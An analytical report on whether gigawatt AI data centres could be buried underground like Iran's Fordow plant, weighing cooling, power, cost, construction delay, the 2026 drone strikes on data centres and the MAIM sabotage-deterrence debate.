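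The owner then has to get rid of the heat, and there are three main ways to do it.

**Evaporation** needs far less water than the 24 cubic metres a second in the main circuit, but the evaporated water is lost. Turning a kilogram of water into vapour takes about 2.26 million joules, so a gigawatt of heat evaporates about 440 kilograms, or 0.44 cubic metres, a second. That is 38,000 cubic metres, or 10 million gallons, a day. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, of the US Naval War College, write for the Modern War Institute that some larger data centres already consume up to 5 million gallons a day. The vapour has to escape into moving air, so the cooling towers need to stand in the open or beneath very large shafts.

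**Dry cooling** blows air over pipes or coils and evaporates no water. Abilene has a closed system of this kind. But air holds far less heat than water. If the air warms by 20 °C, removing a gigawatt of heat takes about 41,000 cubic metres of air a second. At 10 metres a second, it would take 86 tunnels the size of Pickaxe Mountain's to bring that much air underground and at least as many to take it out, so the fans have to stay outside.

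**A river or the sea** can take the heat directly. The owner draws in 24 cubic metres of cold water a second and returns it 10 °C warmer, as coastal power stations already do on a similar scale. This removes the need for fans and towers but limits sites to mountains beside deep or fast-flowing water. Epoch AI adds that warm discharges can harm wildlife and that American law regulates them.

The mountain itself would absorb very little heat. If the walls of the 3.6 kilometres of hall were 30 °C warmer than the surrounding rock, after a month the rock would be taking up only about 4 MW, or 0.4 per cent of the heat. The law firm DLA Piper (2026), writing about mountain halls cooled by seawater, says that the naturally cold rock further reduces the need for cooling, which may be true of a lightly loaded hall.

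An underground store of cold water would help for longer. NVIDIA's newest racks accept cooling water as warm as 45 °C, so every 29,000 cubic metres of water stored at 15 °C could absorb a gigawatt of heat for an hour. A reservoir as large as the halls would last about 12 hours, which is long enough to repair a pump but probably not to rebuild a bombed cooling plant.

Fordow needed far less power and cooling. Its power use is not well documented, but if each of its 3,000 centrifuges used a kilowatt, including its share of lighting and ventilation, the plant would have needed 3 MW. That is probably a large overestimate, yet it is only 0.3% of a gigawatt, or as much as thirteen of the new racks would use. A pipe less than 20 centimetres wide could carry enough water to remove Fordow's heat.

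### What stays outside

Epoch AI's analysts recognise AI data centres from above by their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and substation, where transformers step down the voltage of the incoming power. Burying the racks would leave all three visible.

| Part of the site | Can it go underground? | What still has to reach the surface |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | Yes | Entrances for staff and new equipment |
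| Pumps and heat exchangers | Yes | Large water pipes |
| Fans and cooling towers | Hardly | The equipment itself |
| Transformers | Yes, in halls of their own | High-voltage cables |
| Power lines | Only near the site | The link to the grid |
| Generators | With difficulty | Air, exhaust and fuel |
| Fibre-optic cables | Yes | Narrow ducts, on several routes |

The cooling plant is the largest of these. Colossus 2 had 121 chillers at an early stage, machines that refrigerate water and blow the heat into the air. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), they could support 200 MW, so a gigawatt would need about 600. Iran had at least 19 chillers to spread around the whole Natanz complex. Cooling towers are more compact. Epoch AI estimates that seven handle 210 MW at a Google site in Nebraska, so about 33 could handle a gigawatt.

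Putting a power station inside the mountain would remove the need for a grid connection but make the heat problem worse. For every gigawatt it supplies, a gas plant that turns 40 per cent of its fuel's energy into electricity gives off 1.5 GW of waste heat and takes in roughly two tonnes of air a second. That air would need three or four more tunnels, and the exhaust would need a separate outlet. A nuclear reactor needs no air for combustion, but typically produces about 2 GW of waste heat per gigawatt of electricity.

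A buried AI data centre would therefore have bigger "umbilicals" than any enrichment plant. An attacker could ignore the racks and attempt functional defeat by cutting off the power or cooling. A rival would also know where to look, because cooling equipment on this scale is visible from space and thousands of people build the site. Crusoe expected nearly 5,000 workers at Abilene.

Burial could still be worthwhile because it protects the servers and networking, which account for $26 billion of the $38 billion that a gigawatt costs. If an attack destroys the cooling plant, the chips should shut down before they overheat, and a training run can resume later from its last saved copy. A sudden loss of power does more harm to centrifuges than to chips. The same attacker could destroy both the chips and the cooling if there were no rock above the racks. Burial makes a long shutdown the more likely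 result, and its length depends on how fast crews can replace the outdoor equipment.

### Data centres that are already underground

Companies run data centres inside mountains, but on a much smaller scale than a gigawatt. Lefdal Mine Datacenter, in a former olivine mine on Norway's west coast, has 37 MW in operation and another 43 MW under construction, according to its investor 3i Infrastructure. That is about 4% of a gigawatt today and 8% when the work is finished. BeBeez reports that the site has 12 heat exchangers, each of 7.5 MW, which use cold fjord water to chill a separate freshwater circuit. A gigawatt would need about 133 of these exchangers.

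The disused Lefdal mine could hold the racks of a frontier campus. Baxtel lists up to 120,000 square metres in 75 halls, most of them unused, and only one of the mine's six levels holds computers. In the compact layout, a gigawatt of racks would fill little more than a third of that space. But the mine's power connection supplies only 80 MW, so the campus would need more than twelve times as much electricity, as well as a much larger flow of seawater.

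The Chinese company Tencent has dug more than 30,000 square metres of tunnels into a 100-metre-high hill in Guizhou province. South China Morning Post's *Tencent builds giant bomb shelter in remote Chinese province Guizhou* describes five entrances, each about 15 metres high. But most of the site is outside the hill. According to Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023), the whole complex covers about 470,000 square metres, and the tunnels hold only a sixth of its planned 300,000 servers.

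Israeli developers build data centres underground because they expect missile attacks. Data Center Dynamics reports that Oracle's data centre in Jerusalem occupies 14,000 square metres on four floors, 50 metres down, beneath five levels of parking and a 17-storey building. It also reports a 16 MW site near Jerusalem whose builder says it would survive a direct missile hit. MedOne has the largest plans for underground data centres, but its sites will have only 250 MW between them when complete, according to a company release carried by Mammoth Times (2026).

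These projects don't rule out a buried gigawatt data center, since companies that store bank records or run ordinary cloud services have had no reason to build one. But a gigawatt is a large step up from Lefdal, and the hardest parts of that step are outside the halls.

### The attacks of 2026 in the Gulf

Until 2026 the threat to data centres from bombs and missiles was mostly theoretical. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres. Amazon said that two in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and that a drone had landed near a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026). The strikes caused structural and water damage and interrupted power. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, an industry body, judged this to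 be the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies. Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's facilities.

Amazon divides each cloud region into "availability zones" so that the others can keep running if one fails. The drones put two of the three zones in the Emirates out of service. Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) reported that, as of 30 April, Amazon still expected repairs in both countries to take several months. The drones were far smaller weapons than the MOP, but their effect lasted longer than Iran apparently took to get back into its northern tunnel at Isfahan.

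Evidence for the later incidents is less complete:

- In late March, "drone activity" disrupted Amazon's services in Bahrain again. heise online's *AWS* could not establish whether a drone had hit a data centre or Amazon had disconnected it as a precaution.
- In early April, an attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Dubai's government media office said that shrapnel had fallen on the facade after air defences intercepted the weapon.
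- An Iranian missile or drone damaged a site belonging to Pure Data Centre Group, a London developer. The company then paused all its investment in the Middle East, according to *Drone strikes on data centers spook Big Tech, halting Middle East projects* (2026).

Vogt and Kollars report that Iran also declared 18 large technology companies to be legitimate military targets. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, considers the strikes deliberate but thinks they failed to end the region's AI ambitions. Vogt and Kollars also note that money is still going to multi-gigawatt projects in Saudi Arabia and Oman.

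The sites Amazon lost were cloud data centres, not frontier training campuses. The attacks still show that a state at war will target computing infrastructure, and that light weapons can close it for months. They are poor evidence for deep burial, because a few metres of earth and concrete would probably have kept such drones out of the server halls at much less cost than building inside a mountain. Neither kind of cover would have protected power equipment outside.

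At least one company has already put equipment underground partly because of drones. When Lefdal enlarged its power supply, it put the new transformers in separate halls deep in the mountain. Datacenter Forum quotes Lefdal's marketing chief, Mats Andersson, as saying the main reason was to keep out people and "drones/other unfriendly activity". If that account is accurate, the decision counts as a reaction to drones under the two-part test.

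### What burial would add to the price

Few companies have priced an underground data centre, and the best-known figures come from a seller, Larry Hall, who owns the Kansas firm Survival Condo. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) quotes him as saying that a new underground, nuclear-hardened data centre costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, twice as much as one above ground. The cheapest option the firm has priced was an existing bunker for $45 million. Its floor area is 54,000 square feet, the same as Fordow's. Most of the firm's clients want something small, so these prices may not hold for a gigawatt-scale data centre.

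A separate estimate starts from the volume of rock. The low case uses the compact layout and the tunnelling price assumed for Iran. The high case uses Abilene's more spacious layout and five times that price. Longer pipes, protected transformers and spare power routes would also add, as a guess, 10 to 50 per cent to the $12 billion that a gigawatt site costs without its servers and networking.

| Extra cost for a 1 GW site | Low | High |
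|---|---|---|
| Digging | $0.15 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Pipes, power and protection | $1.2 billion | $6 billion |
| Total | $1.35 billion | $10.8 billion |
| Share of the $38 billion | 4% | 28% |

Hall's rule gives a similar upper figure, since doubling the cost of everything except the servers and networking would add $12 billion, or 32 per cent. Reusing a mine would push the cost towards the low end because the rock has already been dug out. 3i Infrastructure's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter* says this lowers Lefdal's capital cost. An owner who can afford a gigawatt of chips could probably afford to bury them, even at the high estimate.

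### What the delay would cost

The added construction time would be harder to overcome. Epoch AI finds that companies take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. Hall estimates that an underground data centre would take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years for one on the surface.

The digging alone could take that long. Suppose ten crews each drill and blast 3 metres of Pickaxe-sized tunnel a day. Together they would remove 1,440 cubic metres of rock daily, so the compact layout would take eight months and Abilene's layout more than four years. More crews would shorten this, but they would first need access tunnels to reach the rock. Other workers can prepare the power supply during the digging. One to three years seems a fair estimate of the delay for a new site, and a suitable mine could reduce it to months. Fordow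 took at least four years and was far smaller, though Iran built it in secret and under sanctions.

Chips lose value quickly, so the owner would lose money by buying them before the halls are finished. Servers worth $26 billion, with a useful life of three to seven years, would lose $3.7 billion to $8.7 billion in value each year they sat in storage. Over one to three years, the loss would range from $3.7 billion to the full $26 billion, which in most cases is more than the cost of the digging. The main uncertainty is how long the chips stay useful. In Epoch AI's model, a gigawatt site costs about $7 billion a year to run if the equipment lasts seven years and $13 billion if it lasts three.

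A sensible owner would wait and order chips to arrive when the halls are ready, by which time the chips would also be better. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40 per cent a year, so the same gigawatt would do 1.4 times as much computing after one year and 2.7 times as much after three. NVIDIA makes much stronger claims for its own hardware, projecting that its newest racks can train a large model with a quarter as many chips as the previous generation.

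Waiting avoids most of the waste but leaves the owner behind its rivals, who also get the better chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, a gigawatt site that would have matched the record if it had opened on time would have 43 per cent of the record power if it opened a year late, and 8 per cent if it opened three years late. The trend may slow, since the largest site now planned for 2028 would have 2,263 MW, about half of what the trend implies for the middle of that year. Even so, a gigawatt site would have less than half the power of that site.

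How much this matters depends on what the owner wants. A company racing to train the best model could lose the race in a year. A government that wants computing power it can count on in a war may accept older and smaller equipment, as Iran accepted a small plant at Fordow.

The delay happens only once if the halls outlast several generations of chips. Rock makes that less certain, because it fixes the size of the pipes and tunnels. NVIDIA's previous racks used a little over 100 kilowatts each, less than half as much as the new ones, and BeBeez reports that Lefdal is already designing cooling for 400 kilowatts. When chips get hotter, a surface campus can add another row of coolers, but the owner of an underground site might have to dig again or leave some of the floor empty.

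The alternative is to build on the surface and protect the site later. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) argue against postponing security. Their main concerns are espionage and compromised parts, but they also point out that essential infrastructure takes years to arrive. Their argument is even stronger for burial, because a finished campus can't be moved underground. Crews can heap earth over a strengthened roof, but a steel frame with metal panels would not carry much of it.

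### Cheaper protection

Most owners have so far chosen lighter measures than burial. Jones lists blast-proof windows, reinforced doors, fences, vehicle barriers and guards, which are meant to protect against burglars and car bombs. John Bekisz of the security consultancy Guidepost says missile attack "has not been the top priority". Several other measures would protect better against an attack by a state.

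Spare transformers are probably the best value. Large ones can take years to replace, and without them an undamaged hall of chips is useless. If a full set for a gigawatt costs $100 million, which is a guess, it would add about 0.3 per cent to the price of the site. The owner would have to store the spares somewhere else, or in rock as Lefdal does. Harris and Harris write that American data centres depend on Chinese factories for key components, so in a conflict between the two countries the usual supplier might be the attacker.

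On-site power makes a site less dependent on long transmission lines. Abilene has gas turbines, and Colossus 2 has turbines and batteries. But turbines are large outdoor machines that need a steady supply of fuel. Diesel generators can cover an outage, but they need fuel deliveries if it is long. The plans for one site built for Anthropic include 238 diesel generators, according to Epoch AI.

Air defence can protect the outdoor equipment that burial cannot. The analyst Jesse Marks, whom Jones cites, argues that data centres are no more vulnerable to missiles than oil refineries or desalination plants, which Gulf states have defended for years. For Marks, the question is whether governments will protect data centres the same way. The shrapnel at Oracle's building in Dubai shows that even a successful interception can cause damage, though far less than a direct hit. Defences that stop drones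 may also do little against stealth bombers.

Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that the cheapest way to protect data is to keep copies in different regions. The loss of two Amazon zones at once supports this advice, because copies held in the same region could have been lost together. A developer can protect a model's weights this way, though every copy gives thieves another target. But copies of the weights don't replace lost chips, which the developer would need to train its next model.

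Spreading the chips over several sites protects the computing power itself. If ten 100 MW sites replaced a single one-gigawatt site, the owner would lose only a tenth of its capacity when one was destroyed. Serving users is easy to divide among sites, because each request needs only a small part of a data centre and distance adds little delay. Training is harder to divide, and Epoch AI expects most companies to keep training at single sites for now, since links between sites add points of failure and separate campuses may cost more to build. Spreading out also conflicts with the strictest rules for network isolation.

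An owner could also bury only a small part of its compute. A 50 MW site would hold about 220 of the newest racks. In the compact layout, they would need 2,200 square metres of floor, less than half of Fordow's, and 1.2 cubic metres of cooling water a second. Lefdal will be larger than such a site once its current expansion is complete. A 50 MW site could not compete with a gigawatt campus at training frontier models, but it could keep a finished model running for a government or its armed forces. RAND's secure data centres are meant for similar uses, and a builder could put one inside a mountain.

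## Whether rivals would enter the same contest over AI compute

Burying a data centre makes sense only if its owner expects an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), gives the best-known argument that rival states would attack each other's AI projects. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They are concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. They worry most about reaching it through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human help. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of AI research into one.

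The first country to build superintelligent AI might use it to develop weapons that cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrents, or might lose control of it. Either outcome would endanger the rivals, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to sabotage the project before it is complete. A government that foresees this should hesitate to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

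### The ladder of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks from the quietest to the most violent:

1. Spies read a developer's messages and learn what it is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil a training run, for example by tampering with the data or making chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly disable a data centre or a nearby power plant.
4. Missiles or other weapons hit the data centre or its power supply.
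5. The attacker threatens or strikes targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think physical attacks are "likely unnecessary" because the quieter methods are so easy. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, which would help hide sabotage.

An owner could try to protect a data centre from missiles by building it deep underground. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and push total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, and the owner could hardly enlarge the site later to hold ten times as many chips. Burial also wouldn't stop insiders or hackers. A rival could sabotage the site during its long construction, or deter the project by threatening something else the owner values.

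Their estimate of the construction time looks high. Three to five times Abilene's 29 months would be seven to twelve years, but at the digging rates used earlier, burial would add only one to three years. Their cost estimate is plausible only for a very large campus. Even at the high estimate, a buried gigawatt site would cost about $49 billion, so several hundred billion dollars would pay for five to ten gigawatts. More than three-quarters of that money would go on things a surface campus also needs.

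Hendrycks and colleagues also advise states not to protect their data centres in this way. They compare such protection to missile defence, which the United States and the Soviet Union limited by treaty in 1972 because each feared the other might strike first from behind a shield. Rumours of a fortified AI project could cause the same fear, so part of MAIM is to seek formal understandings that nobody will build one, to prevent a contest over buried data centres from starting.

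*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the plan needs data-centre security strong enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage each other. A developer that isolates its network well enough to stop a state would upset that balance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Good network security could therefore start a contest over bunkers.

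### The critics and the reply

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the standoff would hold. They compare it with nuclear deterrence and find that most of the conditions are missing. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI improves in small steps and no single step obviously justifies a strike. A rival may not be able to tell how capable a model is. An attack may also fail, because the owner can rebuild, move its training elsewhere or put its data centres underground.

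They also question whether a government would dare to carry out the threat. The 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that American dominance through AI was less frightening than a nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney write that the United States could instead protect its AI projects, hide their progress and promise massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules. A government that chose this course would have good reason to put its AI compute underground.

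Others argue that the threat gives a state too little reason to stop. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND observed that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well continue and hope the project survives. David Abecassis added that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied to these critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They said that MAIM works by pre-emption, like the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, so it does not need the guaranteed retaliation that nuclear deterrence requires, and it doesn't matter if the victim cannot tell who attacked. They argued that vague limits can deter too, since no rival has tested exactly how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response. They expected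 a recursion to take months or years, and said that a state that raced on regardless would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research.

A data centre's racks could go underground, but its cooling plant could not. The argument that data centres are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily is therefore only partly right.

The comparison with Iran is less helpful to MAIM than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. The United States and Israel set the nuclear programme back, perhaps by one or two years, but Iran had been digging at Pickaxe Mountain since 2020 and did not stop after the bombing. Iran also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, and no one fired on the B-2s. Attackers of American or Chinese data centres would have neither advantage.

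They also say that a state which protects its projects and refuses inspections would give its rivals "ample confirmation" of hostile intentions. That was a reasonable inference in 2025, when few owners had any other reason to build a bunker around a large AI data centre, but the wars of 2026 have given them one.

### Drones give owners a reason to dig

The Emirates were planning a 5-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi when Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in March 2026. In April Iran released a video threatening the campus and showing its supposed location. According to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, officials now expect to spread most of the project across the country. They are considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, and putting some of the data centres underground.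 Mountain sites are under discussion for the most sensitive data, such as military data.

The $30 billion first gigawatt is to go ahead at its current site, with some changes to protect it from air attack. If Reuters' sources are right, the attacks led officials to change the layout, so the new plan passes the two-part test. But G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is progressing as planned, and Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final decision or what the new plan would cost.

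Russia's case involves more damage and firmer plans. *Russia Has Backed Itself into a Corner* (Feoktistov, 2026) recounts that Russian forces attacked Ukrainian data centres first and Ukraine retaliated. Between 8 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's main internet company. All three of Yandex's supercomputers went out of service, including the most powerful that Russia has publicly disclosed.

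Specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) think smoke may have caused much of the damage from the strikes. Yandex cools many of its servers with outside air, so the fans could have drawn in soot, which conducts electricity and can short-circuit the boards. Cleaning might take months, and replacing the NVIDIA chips could take years because equipment is in short supply. The specialists inferred this damage from the data centers' design, but any site cooled with outside air faces the same risk, including a bunker that doesn't filter the air it draws in.

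Russia's digital ministry responded within weeks by approving recommendations for three classes of data centre, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026). The top class covers sites whose loss would disrupt the government for at least an hour, and the ministry wants new ones built underground or in bunkers. Existing sites are to be made harder to see from the air and given several layers of defence. The measures could raise providers' prices by up to 10 per cent.

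Rostelecom, Russia's largest internet provider, plans underground data centres and is discussing one with the mining company Nornickel. But a source at Rostelecom described burial as the last of three levels of protection, after backup copies and spreading the equipment over several sites (Meduza, *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers*, 2026). President Putin has also said that companies may use data centres abroad (Hale, *Putin says Russian companies can now use foreign data centers*, 2026), a large concession from a government that has spent years trying to keep Russian data at home.

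These events are evidence that attacks on data centres lead governments to consider burying them, but they do not yet amount to a cycle. Russia and Ukraine have exchanged attacks of the same kind, and so far only the defenders have announced changes in design. The new bunkers do not exist yet, and nobody has built a weapon to reach them. The attackers also had ordinary wartime motives. Russia is years behind the leaders in AI, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* predicts that the strikes will have minimal effect on the global race.

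They do weaken MAIM's advice against protection. An Emirati or Russian owner now has a good reason to pour concrete and hide equipment. A rival looking at satellite images could not easily tell that work from the start of a secret bid for superintelligence.

### How much delay an attack would buy

One quantitative model estimates how long attacks on compute would delay the United States or China. It sets a target for "effective compute", which is raw computing power multiplied by software efficiency, and calculates when each country would reach it with and without an attack. It puts China's share of the world's compute at about 9 per cent by the time of the attack. It also assumes that the attacked country keeps paying to rebuild, and that more compute leads to better software, which speeds up research further.

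| Attack | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| Destroy 50–90% of existing compute once | Little delay, because new chips soon replace the lost ones |
| Destroy the main chip factories | Nearly ten times the peak delay, but only if the attack comes early |
| Do both | Not much more delay at the peak, but the attack stays effective for longer |
| Do both, then destroy 90% of new compute every month | The longest delay |

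Attacks in the last year before the target delayed superintelligence by at most three years. Across all the cases, the delay ranged from roughly one to five years. A serious attack would also have to hit several dozen places.

A simple calculation shows why a single strike achieves so little. Suppose a country's compute doubles every year, and an attack destroys a share f of it but leaves the chip factories and building sites alone. After t years the country has added 2^t − 1 times its original stock. It is back where it started when that equals f, so:

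t = log₂(1 + f)

Destroying half the compute sets the country back seven months, destroying nine-tenths sets it back eleven, and destroying all of it sets it back only a year. Later goals are delayed less. If the country needed four times its original compute, losing nine-tenths of the original stock would delay it by less than four months.

But if the attacker also destroys nine-tenths of everything built afterwards, the country always has a tenth of the compute it would have had, which puts it log₂(10), or 3.3, years behind. Physical protection makes much difference only in this case. If burial and dispersal let three-tenths of the compute survive and keep running, the delay falls to 1.7 years, and if half survives, it falls to one year.

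Reallocating compute after an attack might help the victim as much as putting data centres underground. In the model, a government that takes nine-tenths of the surviving compute and gives it to its leading developer almost cancels the effect of one combined attack on data centres and chip factories. After a strike on the chip factories alone, the leading developer could end up with more compute than it would have had without the attack. A government can also seize chips in weeks, faster than it can dig underground halls for them.

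The model probably understates the delay in some ways. It counts only lost compute, but an attack would also frighten investors, kill or scatter staff and damage power stations. Its result also depends on software improving very quickly near the end. If better software requires large experiments on many chips, losing the chips would cause a longer delay.

Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold only until states can agree on inspections, so a delay of a few years does not refute it. But such a short delay makes a permanent standoff unlikely, at least if states enforce it by physically attacking compute. An attack might also destroy the trust that an agreement needs, because a state that had lost its data centres to missiles would have strong reason to rebuild in secret and under rock.

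### Which side would pay less

In the first round of the contest, a rival threatens to fire cruise missiles at a hypothetical surface campus that has a gigawatt of IT power and costs $38 billion. The campus would have eight to ten large buildings if it resembled the one in Abilene. Firing ten missiles at each of eight buildings, at $2 million per missile, would cost $160 million, less than half a per cent of the price of the campus.

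The owner responds by burying the racks, at an extra cost of $1.35 billion to $10.8 billion. This is 8 to 68 times the price of the missiles, so burial fails Nitze's test. It could still be worth the money, because it protects servers and networking worth $26 billion. At the low estimate, burial pays for itself if the chance of a destructive attack is above about 5 per cent, but at the high estimate the chance would have to exceed 40 per cent. Neither cost estimate includes the cost of opening one to three years late, which would be the stronger objection for most companies.

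The attacker could next strike the site's cooling and power equipment, which would not require a better penetrator. A gigawatt site needs about 33 cooling towers and a substation, all of them outside. Fifty missiles would cost $100 million and might stop the site for months, though they would leave the chips intact. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of what such a site costs to run, three idle months would waste roughly $1.7 billion to $3.3 billion, less whatever the owner saved on electricity.

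The owner could then buy a second cooling plant, spare transformers and air defences, but these are expensive too. An interceptor for the American Patriot system costs about $4 million, and crews often fire two at each incoming missile, so stopping a $2 million missile often costs about $8 million. The attacker can repeat the strike, or go back to using hackers and insiders.

The table gives rough costs for each kind of attack and the likely response to it. The top of the first range is the budget that the draft SL5 standard assumes for an attacker. The missile figures cover 50 to 150 missiles against a surface site and 25 to 100 against outdoor equipment. The burial figures come from the earlier estimate, and the rest are guesses.

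| Attack | Attacker's cost | Effect on a 1 GW site | Response | Cost of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers or insiders | $10 million to $1 billion | A spoiled training run, or weeks offline | Isolated network, vetted staff | $0.4–4 billion, and slower research |
| Tampering with supplies | $10–500 million | Hidden faults, or months of waiting for parts | Testing, spares, second suppliers | $0.1–2 billion |
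| Missiles against a surface site | $100–300 million | Loss of up to $38 billion | Burial | $1.35–10.8 billion, and 1–3 years |
| Missiles against a buried site's cooling and power | $50–200 million per strike | Months offline, chips intact | Second cooling plant, air defence | $1–5 billion |
| Cutting off chips | $1–20 billion a year in lost sales | No damage, but no new chips | A domestic chip industry, smuggling | Tens of billions over many years |

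If only the cost of weapons is counted, the attacker spends less than the defender in both missile rounds. With burial, the defender had the cost advantage, because Iran could add rock cover for a small fraction of what the United States paid to make its bombs penetrate deeper. An AI data centre cannot use that advantage, because most of what keeps it running is outside the mountain.

Hacking is harder to rank because the ranges for attack and defence overlap. An isolated network protects every model that a developer trains behind it, while an attacker may be able to use a flaw only once before the developer fixes it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI tools to find such flaws automatically, which would make attacks cheaper, but a developer could run the same tools on its own systems first.

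Cutting off chips is slow and costs the seller a lot of business, but it carries the least risk of war. It is also mainly an American option, because the United States and its partners control the supply of the best chips and China depends on imported ones. China could interrupt the American supply only by blockading or attacking Taiwan, which would also damage China's own supply. Burying data centers does not protect them from a chip cutoff. Russia's AI industry was already struggling to secure chips and electricity before any drone attack.

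The price of the missiles would hardly matter in a war between nuclear powers. Suppose a strike on data centres in the United States or China carried a 1 per cent risk of a war costing $10 trillion, about a third of a year's American output. The expected cost would be $100 billion, more than 600 times the price of the 80 missiles. The real figures are unknowable, and a nuclear war would cost far more than $10 trillion. A government would attack only if it thought letting its rival finish was more dangerous than attacking.

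### What favours a repeat

Large AI sites resemble the targets that states have fought over before, because they are valuable and cannot move. Satellites can find them early, and companies announce where most of them are. The biggest sites are also growing, which puts more of a country's compute in one place. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will gather 100,000 or more advanced chips in single clusters so that at least one Chinese developer can keep up with the Americans. It also predicts that China will hide its strengths and weaknesses. Putting clusters in tunnels would help China hide both.

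Data centres have already been attacked. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Amazon concluded in September 2026 that it could not restore access to data held only at two of its facilities damaged in the Gulf attacks. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centres would be targets again if fighting resumed. Ukraine has also attacked a large data centre that Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, was still building. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned that a rival could strike a buried project before it was finished. That danger might persuade an owner to build underground from the start and keep the work secret.

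Governments may take over decisions that companies would make differently. An adviser or general who believes superintelligence will determine the balance of power will not care much about a 28 per cent increase in the price of a site.

### What counts against it

Rivals would have much less reason to compete over depth, because the site's power and cooling equipment is exposed. An attacker who can stop the site by hitting cooling towers and transformers does not need a bomb that goes ten metres deeper, and the owner gains little from ten more metres of rock. Both sides would do better to spend their money on attacking or protecting the outdoor equipment, and the likely contest would be between missiles and air defences.

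Once a training run ends, the developer can easily copy the model's weights to many places, and no bomb can destroy every copy. A strike meant to prevent a dangerous model therefore has to come before training is complete, when the evidence that the model is dangerous is weakest. After that, the attacker can only reduce the number of chips that run it. Enriched uranium posed a similar problem in Iran, because the attackers could wreck centrifuges without knowing where all the uranium was. Unlike model weights, though, a given quantity of uranium can be in only one place at a time.

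Chips age quickly. If servers last three to seven years, an attack on a three-year-old data centre destroys hardware that the owner would soon have replaced with better chips. A tunnel that lasts for decades suits a missile base or a command post better than a data centre.

Most of the large sites also belong to companies, which have to satisfy customers, investors and insurers, and which have cheaper options than burial. After the Gulf attacks, most of Amazon's customers recovered by using copies in other regions. These commercial reasons against burial are weakest where the state is close to the business, which helps explain why the clearest plans for burial come from such companies. G42's controlling owner is the Emirati national security adviser, and Rostelecom would be building for government clients.

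The strongest reason to doubt a repeat is that China has nuclear weapons and working air defences. The United States could bomb Fordow because Iran had no nuclear weapons and, by then, hardly any working air defence. American B-2s would have to cross defended airspace to reach a Chinese mountain, and China has even less ability to deliver conventional weapons to sites deep in the United States. Vogt and Kollars likewise conclude in a Modern War Institute article that location protects American and Chinese sites from all but the most aggressive attacks.

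During the Cold War, the superpowers dug despite nuclear deterrence. They were burying the weapons and command posts that deterrence depended on, and each feared a nuclear first strike. If AI came to matter as much to national survival, rivals might bury a few data centres for the same reasons. They would probably start with the small ones that run military systems in wartime, which are also the cheapest to bury.

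The United States and China seem unlikely to enter a contest between ever-deeper AI data centres and ever-heavier penetrators in the next few years, because hacking, spying and limits on chip sales are cheaper and less dangerous for both. In places where drones and missiles are already falling, some data centres will likely be buried, but most of these will probably be shallow and much smaller than a gigawatt. This judgement could be wrong if a government became convinced that a rival was within months of superintelligence, because it might then accept risks that look absurd today.

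### Signs that a cycle had begun

The first sign of such a contest would be an owner changing the depth or layout of a frontier site because of a particular weapon. Contracts that specify how many metres of rock must cover the site would be good evidence, as would a gigawatt campus with most of its cooling plant behind thick walls. An underground data centre would not be enough by itself to show this, because companies have other reasons to build there. Lefdal moved into its mine for cheap space and cold water, and companies have put servers in old bunkers for years. The final version of the Emirati plan will be an early test.

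The second sign would be attackers responding to what data-centre owners had built. Military budget requests sometimes describe a new weapon's intended targets, as the 2011 request for the MOP did. A request that listed data centres or their cooling systems would show such a response. A test range with a replica of a server hall in a tunnel would also show it. The construction at White Sands doesn't count, because all its known purposes concern other targets.

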